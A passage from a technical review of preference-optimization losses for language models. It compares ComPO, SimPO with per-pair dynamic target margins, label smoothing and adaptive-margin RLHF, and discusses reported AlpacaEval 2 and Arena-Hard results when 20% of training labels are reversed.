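The margin in ComPO is also not a score margin, so ComPO may be learning from pairs with a clear winner, like those Huang and colleagues selected for ordinary training. Running ComPO with the labels reversed would show how much of the gain depends on which response is labeled as preferred.

### Giving each pair its own target

Other losses keep every pair but change how hard each one pushes. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, start from SimPO, whose loss subtracts a fixed target from the model's own margin $m$. They give each pair $i$ a separate target $\gamma_i$:

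$$-\log\sigma(m_i - \gamma_i)$$

Each pair's gradient weight becomes $\sigma(\gamma_i - m_i)$ instead of DPO's $\sigma(-m_i)$, so a higher target increases the pair's weight. The method sets the targets during training by minimizing the same loss over $\gamma_i$, with a penalty that keeps them from becoming too unequal. Lowering a target reduces the loss most where the margin is small, so close pairs end up with low targets and clear pairs with high ones.

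The table compares the weights for three invented pairs. The dynamic targets are 0.5 for the first and last pairs and 1.5 for the second. The last column shows label smoothing with an assumed flip rate of 10%, which changes the weight to $\sigma(-m) - 0.1$.

| Model's own margin | No target | Fixed target of 1 | Dynamic target | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (close) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
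| 3 (clear) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| −3 (against the label) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

With the fixed target, the close pair pushes the model almost six times as hard as the clear one, and dynamic targets reduce that ratio to about three. Sun and colleagues describe their method as a form of label smoothing that adapts to each pair, but label smoothing pulls the clear pair's margin back, while a high target widens it further. Neither method does much about the last pair, and pairs with an obvious winner but a reversed label would often look like that one.

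On clean data, the method raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 1 to 2 points on three models and by 5.7 on Qwen2.5-7B. To test it with label noise, Sun and colleagues reversed 20% of the training labels at random and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct. $\beta$-SimPO, one of the rival methods, filters out ambiguous pairs. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and then the Arena-Hard score, in per cent:

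| Loss | Original labels | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 29.3 / 20.7 | 24.5 / 18.7 |
| SimPO with label smoothing | 28.9 / 22.2 | 25.8 / 19.6 |
| $\beta$-SimPO | 29.4 / 22.6 | 26.3 / 18.9 |
| SimPO with dynamic targets | 31.2 / 22.9 | 25.9 / 21.9 |

Dynamic targets had the best average score with the reversed labels, but mainly because they already scored higher before the labels were reversed. On AlpacaEval 2, their score fell by 5.3 points, compared with 4.8 for plain SimPO and 3.1 for each of the other two methods. On Arena-Hard, their score fell the least. Standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are about 1.4 points, so the differences between methods with reversed labels could be due to chance.

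The test also uses the wrong kind of noise for the method. Lowering the weight of close pairs makes sense when errors are concentrated in them, but the test makes errors equally common on every pair. A better test would reverse labels more often on pairs with smaller score margins.

### Learning weak preferences at the expense of strong ones

Win rates are an indirect way to find out whether close pairs contain a preference that a model can learn. A more direct way is to measure accuracy on close pairs that the model has not seen. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* does this for a loss that uses annotators' judgements of which of two pairs shows the stronger preference. The weaker pair's current implicit margin, held fixed during the update, then becomes the target for the stronger one:

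$$-\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}\big)$$

If the stronger pair has a margin of 0.5 and the weaker one 2, the stronger pair gets a weight of 0.82. If the margins are swapped, its weight is 0.18. The loss therefore changes the model most when the model has the strengths of two preferences in the wrong order. To stabilize training, the researchers keep the target between zero and a fixed maximum.

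They tested two ways of matching up the pairs in UltraFeedback, using the dataset's scores in place of an annotator. In the first, every pair served equally often as the stronger of two, so fairly weak preferences got as large a share of the training as strong ones. In the second, they matched pairs at random, so strong preferences came up more often. With the first method, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the labels of unseen pairs about 8 percentage points more accurately than with the best rival loss. The improvement came from pairs with small score margins, and accuracy fell on pairs with large ones.

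The labels on UltraFeedback's small-margin pairs are thus not only noise, since they contain a preference that carries over to new pairs. Part of that preference may be a consistent bias in the models that rated the responses, because the test labels came from the same kind of ratings. However, the model trained on randomly matched pairs produced better answers, even though it was less accurate overall. The researchers warn that improving on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones can lower the quality of a model's writing.
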